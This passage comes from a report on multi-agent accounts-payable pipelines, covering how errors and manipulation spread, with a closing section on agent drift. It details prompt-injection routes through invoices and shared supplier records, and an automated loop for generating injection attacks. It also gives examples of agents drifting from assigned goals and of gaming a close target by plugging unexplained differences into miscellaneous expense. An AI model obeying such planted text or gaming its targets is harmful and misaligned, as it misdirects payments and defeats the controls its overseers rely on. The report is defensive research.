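| Text examined | GPT-4o judge | Program with reference values | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
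| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline in detection happened before the writer began, when the analyst replaced raw figures with calculations. To check a growth rate, a detector has to recover the two figures it was calculated from. The reviewer made few changes to the text, and detection stayed almost the same at that stage.

In Singh and Pawar's results, 97.7% of errors were detectable at the first stage, although they write that all of them were. At least one of the two detectors caught every error at some stage, and 244 of the 346 errors were caught at all four stages.

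The percentages also count errors that had dropped out of the text. In a later experiment with a different model, about a third of the planted errors were missing from the writer's prose, though nobody had checked it. A detector can't find an error that is missing from the text, so part of the decline probably comes from figures the writer left out.

A better judge catches more errors but still misses some. Singh and Pawar tested four more models on the researcher's text, and detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen caught 98% of the wrong percentages but only 86% of the wrong dollar amounts, which were more often plausible. These models are behind today's best, but a stronger model without the source would still have trouble with the licence invoice, because a one-month service period looks normal.

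### What the gates caught

In their last experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the chain with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. The second used a program to compare the finished report with reference values. The third ran the same program as a gate after each of the first three agents, and each gate passed a note with its corrections to the next agent.

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Three gates |
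|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted error left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that when a company verifies matters more than whether it verifies. The end check could flag errors, but no agent revised the report afterwards, so the check could not reduce the number of errors. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is about what two runs of the same unchecked chain might produce. A fair comparison would have let the end check send the report back for correction.

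The gates also had the correct figures to compare against. An accounts payable department can similarly check the price against the purchase order, but it can check the service period only if the order or a contract record includes the term.

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for longer chains. It multiplies the miss rates of the gates to get the share of errors that survive, in the same way that the earlier calculation multiplied the success rates of the steps. The first gate missed 24.6% of errors, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%, so the formula gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%. In fact, 23.1% of the errors passed every gate. (The 16.2% in the final reports is lower, presumably because some of those errors dropped out on their own.)

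The formula fails because the gates tended to miss the same errors. The first gate missed 85 of the 346, and the other two together caught only 5 of those. If the gates had missed errors independently, the other two would have caught about 48. Almost every error the later gates flagged was one that the first gate had already found and the next agent had not fixed. All three gates used the same program and the same reference values, so an unusual number format that made one gate miss an error could make all three miss it. A second gate is more useful if it checks against a different source, such as the contract instead of the purchase order.

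The third gate's miss rate of 89.3% is also misleading. Singh and Pawar take it as evidence that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are in prose. But they divided by all 346 planted errors, and by then most were gone:

| Gate | Errors flagged, as a share of all 346 | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged, as a share of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | about 78% |
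| After the analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | about 74% |
| After the writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | about 43% |

Detection still falls, but much less steeply than one would expect from the miss rates. The second gate did nearly as well as the first on the errors it could have found.

An early gate is still the best choice for the licence. The earlier comparison of one check at the end with checks at six steps assumed that a check works equally well anywhere in the chain, but these results suggest that it works better near the source. A company should therefore compare the extracted dates with the PDF and the order before the coding agent runs. How much this helps is uncertain because Singh and Pawar studied reports, not ledger entries, and planted no errors smaller than 15% in the dollar amounts.

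The gate itself should also write the correct value into the record. In 87 of the 266 flagged cases, the next agent removed the false figure but did not insert the right one. Those gaps explain most of the lower consistency score. The scoring model had no access to the filings, so it could score a fluent report with false figures higher than an accurate one with a gap.

### Gates with the wrong reference values

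Gates can also do harm. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested gates that check each hand-off against stored rules, such as price limits and tax treatments, without using a language model. Elina works for the company that makes Maat, a commercial product. The test covered six simulated workflows, including a six-agent chain from sales lead to invoice.

The first version of the paper reported that the gates improved results in all six workflows. Elina then reread all 94 cases in which a gate had stopped the chain. The gate had caught the planted defect in 45 cases and a real but unplanted defect in 13, and one case was a justified referral to a person. The other 35 were false alarms, and several of the scoring programs had counted them as successes.

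On the invoice chain, 8 of the 20 stops were false alarms. The gates raised the average score by 29.1% if those runs are excluded, but lowered it by 15.9% if they count as failures. The second figure is harsh because a person could review a stopped invoice and let it continue, though the review takes time.

The gates made the same mistakes consistently. In four cases, the gate flagged an insurance agent's correct refusal of a claim because its rules contained the payout for a valid one. In eight, the gate treated a correctly empty field as missing data. A licence gate could make both kinds of mistake. It might compare this year's dates with last year's contract, or block every invoice for a one-off purchase because it has no service period.

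A gate that checks only format would miss the licence error, because "1 to 31 December" is a valid date range. Similarly, in one of Elina's demonstrations, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount when the contract allows 10%. The arithmetic is correct and every field has the right type, so only a comparison with the contract catches the error.

### Whether later agents can repair an early mistake

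The later agents in Singh and Pawar's chain could not look up the original figures. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a chain in which all three agents see the original multiple-choice question. A planner proposes an answer, an executor answers after seeing the planner's choice, and a critic gives the final answer. Barrak tested eight combinations of three models on 673 questions about logic, programming and school-exam subjects.

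Depending on the subject, the planner's error rate ranged from 0.8% to 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 11% to 40% for GPT-4o. On average, executors repaired an earlier mistake in 1% to 10% of cases, depending on the model, and critics did so in 3% to 5%. Both also spoiled a correct answer in up to 1.9% of cases. Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure.

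That tendency is probably real, but the scoring rule exaggerates it. When all three agents are wrong, the rule attributes the error to the planner, even if the question was so hard that the other two would have failed without the planner's influence. The "planner" also proposes a full answer, not just a plan.

Some chains repaired far more errors than average. On the exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong about 40% of the time as planner. When Claude was the executor and Gemini the critic, the final answers were wrong only 9% of the time, so the later agents fixed roughly three quarters of the mistakes. With GPT-4o in all three roles, the final error rate was 23%. Later agents can evidently repair many errors if they see the original question, especially if they are better models than the first. In the licence chain, an accruals agent has a chance of finding the wrong date if it opens the contract,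 but almost none if it sees only the prepaid account.

Barrak also compared simple hand-offs with structured ones, in which each agent's output has a fixed format and goes into a log. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 36. The largest gain came on the programming questions with Claude in all three roles, where accuracy rose from 61% to 98%. But Claude scored 54% on these questions when it worked alone and 96% as planner, before any hand-off. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the hand-offs, perhaps the prompt or the answer format. The structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model.

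### How the arrangement of agents matters

A linear chain is only one way to connect agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised group, an orchestrator directs the agents and checks their results. Decentralised agents debate, and hybrid groups combine an orchestrator with some debate. Every configuration had about the same computing budget.

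The paper's most striking numbers are for error amplification, which was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. It is tempting to read these as 17 times and 4 times as many wrong answers, but they measure something else. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the text that agents generated while working, as an indication of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The number of failed tasks differed far less:

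| Arrangement | Error amplification in the working record | Average success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to find out what predicts success. Amplification was not a significant predictor by itself (p = 0.658, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). It was significant in combination with the single agent's score (p = 0.022), but not after a correction for the number of factors they tested. They also used the same amplification value for each arrangement on all six benchmarks, so the model could hardly separate the effect of amplification from other differences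 between arrangements.

The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, every kind of group beat the single agent, by 57% to 81% in relative terms. The centralised group averaged 0.631, against 0.349 for the single agent. This work divides easily, since one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Each step there depends on the one before, and the groups spent their budget discussing tasks that a single agent finished in three moves.

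In accounts payable, one invoice moves through steps that depend on each other, while a month-end close includes many reconciliations that agents can do in parallel. But the financial benchmark tests research, not bookkeeping, and a crafting game is a poor model of an invoice chain. The closest of the six benchmarks may be WorkBench, a set of common office tasks with 16 tools. Groups of agents did between 11% worse and 6% better on it than one agent. Splitting the work among agents is therefore unlikely by itself to make a payables process much more accurate.

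An orchestrator did reduce omissions, which matter for the licence. Agents working alone left out information they needed in 16–25% of cases, while centralised groups did so in 8%. Calculation errors fell much less, from 21–24% to 18%. This suggests that an orchestrator is better at noticing a missing service period than a wrong one.

### How errors spread from agent to agent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how errors spread between agents. They count an agent as having adopted an error if its output either states the error or depends on it. The coding agent in the licence example meets the second condition. Its output contains no date, but the agent would have chosen a different account without the wrong date.

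Their model has two main parameters. The first, β, is the probability that an agent holding the error passes it to a connected agent in one round of messages. The second, δ, is the probability that an agent drops the error between rounds. Let *sᵢ* be the probability that agent *i* holds the error now. In the next round it is

(1 − δ)·sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)·[1 − ∏(1 − β·sⱼ)],

where the product covers every agent *j* that sends messages to agent *i*. The first part is the chance that agent *i* already had the error and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not have the error but adopts it from at least one of the others.

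Fitted to experiments, β was 0.92 in a layered chain, 0.67 in a group with a central agent and 0.37 in a group where all agents talk to each other. Errors can still spread quickly in the last group because each agent can receive the same error from several others. If three agents have the error, a fourth adopts it in the next round with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. In the licence chain, at 0.92 per hand-off, an error would pass through all six hand-offs about 61% of the time (0.92⁶). The fitted δ was at most 0.025, so agents almost never dropped an error once they had it.

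These values probably overstate the risk from a misread invoice, because Xie and colleagues planted the error, an outdated notice about a data source, in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents tend to follow. The error eventually reached every agent in five of the six software frameworks they tested, including some frameworks that had a reviewer.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In two frameworks with a central agent, or orchestrator, an error that began there reached all the agents. An error that began with an ordinary worker reached 10% of the agents in one framework and 16% in the other. Mistakes therefore do the most damage at the orchestrator, which also makes it a good place to check for errors and block them.

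Errors were harder to correct late because more work relied on them. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step, agents had produced one round of work that relied on the error, compared with 3.9 rounds by the sixth step. The difference between correcting early and late is larger in accounting, where the company may have paid the supplier or closed the month in the meantime.

The model assumes that an error upstream can only raise the risk downstream. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the same assumption in a related method, *PropUQ-MAS* (2026). But real agents sometimes become more careful when they receive something odd. A service period that ends before it begins might prompt the coding agent to open the PDF, while a plausible wrong date would not.

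### Measuring the spread in a particular chain

A company could find out how errors move through its own chain by planting some in a test copy. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a method for this called REPA, short for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents. It measures how each agent responds to errors and combines the measurements to predict the effect on the final answer. The steps are these:

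1. Run the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and keep everything else the same.
2. Have another model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. The scores go from 0 to 1 and cover four types of error, including false facts and invented content.
3. For each agent, estimate how the planted error and the outputs of earlier agents combine to change its input. Call this relationship *A*.
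4. Estimate separately how a change in the agent's input changes its output. Call this *M*.
5. Put the agents in the order in which they run. Apply *A* and then *M* for the first agent, pass the predicted change to the second agent, and continue to the end.
6. Compare the prediction with the actual change in the final answer on new tasks.

In a chain of two agents with one type of error, the predicted final change is M₂ × A₂ × M₁ × A₁ × the size of the planted error. If the planted error scores 0.8, both *A* values are 1, and the first agent passes on 90% of a change (M₁ = 0.9) and the second 50% (M₂ = 0.5), the prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Separating *A* from *M* shows whether an agent is producing errors or just receiving them.

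Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, using three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean that it had put the test conditions in the right order from least to most affected. The best method that skipped the intermediate agents reached 0.47.

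REPA was much less accurate about the size of the effects. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. A company could use REPA to decide which hand-off most needs a gate, but not to estimate how many invoices will end up wrong. About 100 measurements per agent gave fairly stable estimates, and a company that handles thousands of invoices could collect that many. Nobody has yet shown that REPA works on accounting tasks.

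In the experiments, a planted error also lowered accuracy more when it was in material that several agents read. Accuracy then fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. In accounting, several agents read the supplier master file and the contract register. A wrong licence term in the contract register could mislead the coding agent, the accruals agent and the gate that compares them.

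### What a hand-off record should carry

Free text is a poor way to pass on an invoice. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) points out that readers of a free-form summary cannot tell which statements system records support and which rest on someone's memory. A hand-off can also weaken a restriction, so that "Do not pay until legal confirms the term" becomes "legal may want to look at the term". In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a model auditor found no such loss when an agent received a restriction directly, but found it in 28.3% of cases when the hand-off put a deadline before the restriction or left an unresolved approval to the next agent.

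Typed fields, which accept only one kind of value, such as a date or an amount, solve part of this problem. Code can calculate that 1 to 31 December is one month and compare that with a twelve-month order. But a correctly formatted value can still be wrong. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which typed fields did not reliably preserve restrictions better than free text.

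Chen and colleagues tested a stricter record on invented tasks with small models. For each requirement, the first agent had to give an exact quotation from the request and a rule that code could check. Code then discarded any item whose quotation did not appear in the request. Code that checked the final decisions against the rules caught 78.7% of violations, while a language model checking the same runs caught 59.0%.

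The first agent's reading remained the weak point. When Chen and colleagues supplied a perfect list of requirements, no violations got through. With lists that the agents wrote themselves and no attacker involved, two of the three main models did slightly worse with the stricter record than with ordinary typed fields. (The record also has a digital signature, which protects it from changes on the way but cannot correct a mistake that was there at the start.)

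A quotation check would not catch the licence error by itself, because "1 to 31 December" really is on the invoice. The record has to show that there was a second date range:

| Part of the record | Entry for the licence | How the next step can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Source link | The PDF, with the page, line and exact words for each value | Code confirms that the words are there, and an agent or reviewer can open the page |
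| Typed fields | Amount, currency, start date, end date and term in months | Code compares the term with the order and the contract |
| Origin of each value | Read from the invoice, inferred, or missing | A gate stops inferred or missing dates before coding |
| Stated uncertainty | Two date ranges found: a billing period and a licence term | A person or a second agent decides which one applies |

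The last row needs to stay attached to the invoice through to the commentary. *PropUQ-MAS* explains that a later agent can be confident in its own output even when an earlier input was wrong. The treatment of a one-month service is straightforward, so the coding agent's own confidence score would be high.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single score is not enough to convey uncertainty at a hand-off and proposes attaching a representation taken from the model's internal state. An accountant could not read this representation, and a company that combines agents from several makers would probably have trouble passing it between them. A plain list of the alternatives is easier to store and check. If the extraction agent has to list every date range on the invoice, and not only those it marks as uncertain, the list also helps when the agent gives a wrong answer with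 high confidence.

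## How manipulation enters through documents and spreads

The misread licence invoice was an accident, but an attacker can create the same kind of false record on purpose. Accounts payable is an obvious target because its first agent must open files from outsiders and an agent a few steps later can send money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that one agent able to create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments can undo decades of financial controls by combining those powers in a single identity. Splitting the powers among several agents helps only if the later agents check what the earlier ones send.

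### The fraud that already works on people

From about 2013 to 2015, a Lithuanian named Evaldas Rimasauskas tricked Facebook and Google into wiring more than $120 million to bank accounts he controlled (Bloomberg, *Scammer Gets Five Years for $120 Million Theft From Facebook and Google*). According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, he registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer that did regular multimillion-dollar business with both victims. Employees then received emails, seemingly from the manufacturer's staff, telling them to pay what their companies owed the manufacturer into accounts in Latvia and Cyprus.

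The victims owed the money for legitimate goods and services, so a three-way match would probably have found nothing wrong, because it doesn't normally check where the payment is going. Rimasauskas also used forged invoices, contracts and letters, but these went to the banks to justify the large transfers.

This type of fraud is called business email compromise. A criminal impersonates a supplier, an executive or a colleague by email, or takes over their real account, and gets an employee to send money. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts 2025 losses at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud. The total includes schemes that don't involve suppliers, but as CyberScoop points out, it covers only crimes that victims reported.

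### Three routes into a chain

**False data.** Suppose a criminal sends a copy of the $120,000 licence invoice with a different bank account on it. The extraction agent reads the account number correctly and saves it in the company's system, where nothing shows that it came from a stranger. If the payment agent pays that account, the criminal gets the money, although no agent has made a mistake. If it pays only accounts in the supplier master file, the criminal also has to get the file changed, usually with a message saying that the supplier has a new bank.

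Matching suppliers by name gives little protection, since the Latvian company had exactly the right name. Its registration number would have been different, but a forger can copy the real number from a genuine invoice.

**Prompt injection** is text in a document or message that an agent treats as an instruction although it did not come from the agent's operator. The text can be in an email, a line description or a part of a PDF that a person wouldn't notice. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes several ways to deliver it. In passive methods, the attacker hides the text in material that a model later retrieves, such as a web page. In active methods, the attacker sends it to an automated system, for instance by email. An attacker can also trick a user into entering it. An attacker can use the active method on an invoice mailbox without breaking into any system.

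The effect of the planted text depends on the first agent's tools. An agent that can edit supplier records may do the damage itself. One that can only fill in the invoice record can still enter a false value, such as "verified" beside a new bank account, or copy the planted text into a notes field. The next agent receives this in the usual format from an internal agent, whose work it has probably been instructed to rely on. A filter on incoming email won't check the text again. Typed fields can keep the planted text from spreading further, but they won't catch a false "yes" in an approval field, because it has the correct type.

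**Corrupted shared records.** Agents in a chain may share a memory, meaning stored notes from earlier tasks, and they usually share the supplier master file. Once a false bank account is in that file, the attacker doesn't need to do anything more. When the supplier next sends a genuine invoice with every field correct, the payment agent looks up the account in the file and pays the attacker. A gate that compares the payment with the master file also passes it, because the file contains the same false account. Microsoft's Payables Agent may also search past transactions to identify a supplier, so one wrong match could be repeated on later invoices.

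### How often planted instructions work

Researchers often measure these attacks using AgentDojo, a simulated environment from 2024. An agent with tools for banking, office work, travel or Slack messages carries out a user's request, and an attacker has planted text in some of the material it reads. The attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, first tested ten models on AgentDojo with seven fixed attack templates. They then attacked the banking tasks much harder, using a program trained by reinforcement learning, an AI agent that revised its attempts after seeing the response, and seven human experts who worked a total of 144 hours. Finally, they replayed every attack they had found against six of the models.

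| Model | Success of fixed attacks, all AgentDojo tasks | Success of pooled attacks, banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 100.0% |

The pooled figures show the worst case, counting a combination of user task and attacker's goal as broken if any attack in the pool worked. They don't give the chance that one planted email will succeed, but the worst case matters because an attacker can send as many emails as they like. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on only 40-odd combinations, so Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 differ by about two cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 looked almost immune to the fixed attacks but failed in nearly every combination in the pooled results. Haiku, GPT-5.4 mini and Flash Lite are also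 small, cheap models of the kind a company might choose for reading thousands of invoices.

Finding attacks that work doesn't take 144 hours of expert time. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated the search as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a ranking of the planted texts tried so far and how often each one worked.
2. It suggests why some did better and what kind of defence the target may have.
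3. It writes a new text, and the program tries it on the target agent.
4. The result goes into the ranking, and the cycle repeats.

After six cycles, GPT-4o-mini with no defence carried out the attacker's task in 52.4% of cases. The best of four earlier automated attacks succeeded in 23.1% with the same number of trials. The attacker can't see inside the agent and learns only whether an attempt has succeeded. This is realistic for payment fraud, since a thief can tell when money arrives.

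Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are more dangerous. They sorted user requests into three groups: those that state the action and all its details, those that state the action but leave details such as the payee and amount to a document, and those that leave the action itself to outside content, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. With fixed attacks and no defence, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's task in 87.5% of cases in the last group, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two. Most invoice work resembles "Pay the bill in this file", which belongs to the middle group. An agent told to deal with whatever arrives in the mailbox is closer to the last group, so a company can probably reduce its risk just by giving narrower instructions.

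### From the first agent to the one that pays

Both studies tested single agents. In a payables chain, the effect of planted text often has to pass through several hand-offs before it reaches an agent that can pay. The spread of the outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted is a rough guide to what happens after the first agent has accepted planted text, although the notice wasn't an attack.

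Let *r* be the probability that planted text manipulates the extraction agent, and β the probability that each hand-off passes the effect on. Payment preparation is three hand-offs later, so the effect reaches it with probability r × β³. With r = 19%, the worst case for GPT-5.5, and β = 0.92, the value that Xie and colleagues fitted for a layered chain, this is about 15%. These numbers come from different experiments, neither of which used invoices, so 15% is not a forecast. But if hand-offs pass on the effect at anywhere near this rate, adding more agents does little to stop an attack.

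A gate that stops 80% of what reaches it would reduce the 15% to 3%. But a company will probably measure its gates' catch rate on ordinary mistakes, such as misread dates, which don't change in response to a gate. An attacker who learns that the gate flags payments above $50,000 to new bank accounts will send an invoice for $49,000, so the real catch rate against fraud may be much lower than the measured one.

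Shared records can spread an attack to several agents at once. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, errors in shared material did far more damage than errors that only one agent received.

Manipulation is harder to control when suppliers use their own agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that cross organisational boundaries, in a report for the Australian government called *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. A company can test, restrict or switch off any agent in its own chain, but if a supplier's agent writes the invoices and answers questions about them, the company can control only its own side of the exchange.

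### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group, which North Korea denies. The thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools, though the theft was not a payables fraud.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew who else worked on the wallets. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained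 malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes before moving on to others.

People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Ori Segal, the head of a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. He says the other steps used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and that none of them required a model. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) puts more blame on AI because the first engineer was trying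 to install an AI coding tool when the infection happened. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, made the broader claim that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

These claims are about different things. Zhao was describing what AI does for attackers in general. In Landymore's account, the coding tool was only the bait, since the malware came from a malicious advertisement. Segal's reading fits the published sequence best, but the internal tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others, which may have been an essential step.

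Constantin and Segal describe the attackers using the tool from inside the company, but they don't describe a document that tricked it, so the theft is not a clear case of prompt injection. It suggests another risk for payables. An attacker who has taken over a clerk's computer can give the clerk's agent orders directly, and checking invoices for instructions won't help, because the orders seem to come from the authorised user. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance responded by rebuilding systems and withdrawing the affected engineers' credentials.

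Segal called the theft the first large incident in the public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. If that is right, no large loss from prompt injection in a company's payables had been made public before then. Smaller losses may well have occurred. Companies don't always report fraud, and the FBI's list of the ten costliest types of crime has no category for deceived agents. A supplier payment that an agent misdirected would probably be recorded as business email compromise, whether the cause was a planted instruction or a false account number.

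### Filters and other treatments of the text

The simplest defence is a filter that scans incoming text and removes or flags anything that looks like an instruction. Ma and colleagues tested several on GPT-4o-mini, along with DRIFT, which limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request:

| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
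| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The PIGuard and ProtectAI filters also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed text the agents needed. When a request leaves the action to outside content, an attacker can write the planted text as ordinary data, with no sign of an attack for a filter to detect. A false bank account on an invoice is hard to detect for the same reason.

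Zhang and colleagues propose turning untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Models learn to follow instructions mostly from text, so they are less likely to obey the same words in a picture. In the pooled banking attacks, this reduced the attack success rate from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rate barely fell, to 97.8%.

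The method suits invoices poorly. It offers no protection when the document is already an image, such as a scanned PDF. Models reading images are also most likely to misread exact strings of characters, such as bank account numbers. If a chain begins with text recognition, as Microsoft's does, the company would have to turn the recognised text back into an image for the agent.

### Keeping outside text away from the agent that can act

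A stronger defence limits what planted text can do when it gets through. One agent reads the invoice but can only fill in a few typed fields. Another prepares the payment and never sees the email or PDF. Planted text can still cause false values in those fields, but its instructions can't reach the agent that handles money.

Several research systems enforce a similar separation. CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of information came from, and ROPE allows a sensitive value only if it can trace the value back to the user. Rewording the attack doesn't defeat such a rule if the rule is correctly specified. Progent restricts which tools the agent may call, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o-mini.

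Defences against manipulation also make agents less useful. In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of five models. DRIFT reduced task completion by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7.

Part of this drawback comes from tasks like "pay the bill in this file". The account number is in the file, so a strict rule against using outside values would block genuine payments as well as fraudulent ones. A payables department can often avoid the problem by using the invoice to identify the supplier and taking the account number from the master file. The amount still comes from the invoice, but the purchase order limits it.

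### Payment rules, call-backs and delays

Ordinary code can enforce the most important limits outside the model, where no wording in a document can change them. For example:

- The payment system sends money only to the account in the supplier master file.
- No agent that reads outside documents can edit that file.
- A payment above the amount on the purchase order stops until a person has reviewed it.
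- Any change of bank details puts a hold on payments to that supplier.

(How to divide these permissions among agents and people is a matter of segregation of duties.)

Signatures, like these rules, depend on the records behind them. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examined Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which requires a digitally signed mandate for an agent's payment. The model that interprets the user's wishes also writes the mandate, so text planted in its input can alter the mandate before it is signed, resulting in a valid signature for a payment the user did not want.

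Someone therefore has to confirm that a bank change is real before it enters the master file, usually by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. The number must not come from the message that announced the change, since a criminal would supply their own. An agent that searches the mailbox for a contact could easily make that mistake. A call to the real manufacturer would probably have exposed the scheme against Google and Facebook. The method is weaker for new suppliers, for which the company has no trusted number yet. It also fails if an attacker changed the phone number in the master file before changing the bank account, so changes to contact details need their own check.

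A company could hold the first payment to any new account for three working days and notify the supplier through its old contact details, which gives people time to act on doubts. The delay achieves little if nobody makes contact, because the supplier may not notice that a payment is missing until the invoice is overdue. The scheme against Google and Facebook lasted about two years. Delays also annoy honest suppliers and can cost early-payment discounts, so it makes sense to limit them to new or changed accounts. Recovering money afterwards is much less reliable. Five days after the Binance theft, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, less than half of what the thieves took.

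## How agents depart from the goals and rules they were given

An agent can depart from its instructions even when no attacker is involved and every document is correct. People often call this "drift", but the word covers three different problems:

| Problem | What happens | Example from the financial close |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | The agent's pursuit of its goal shifts during a long run, although nobody has changed its instructions | In week one, a reconciliation agent investigates every difference. By week four, it copies last month's explanations |
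| Target gaming | The agent meets a measured target in a way that defeats the target's purpose | The books must close by Friday with no unexplained differences, so the agent posts the last $4,300 to miscellaneous expense |
| Configuration change | Someone changes the model, prompt or threshold, and the agent's behaviour changes with it | The new prompt tells the agent to "resolve" differences instead of "explain" them, and it starts posting adjustments |

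The $4,300 entry is a plug, like the forced balances in AccountingBench. Although any of the three problems could produce the same ledger entry, their remedies differ. Restarting the agent with a clean history may fix goal drift, but it won't help if the target rewards plugs.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a fund's shares. The system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions to a model, set the agent's goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that supported the opposite goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent, without this pressure, put into companies that suited its assigned goal, minus the share it put into them under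 pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models, all from 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal.

In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. All the models were worse at selling shares they already held than at choosing new ones. An accruals agent with the same weakness might apply a new policy to new contracts but leave last quarter's schedule uncorrected.

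The drift probably comes from agents copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When Arike and colleagues replaced those actions with random text, agents drifted more as the amount of random text grew, but a single long filler message had little effect. They call this evidence only suggestive. They also advise against using the test to compare later models because it is too easy.

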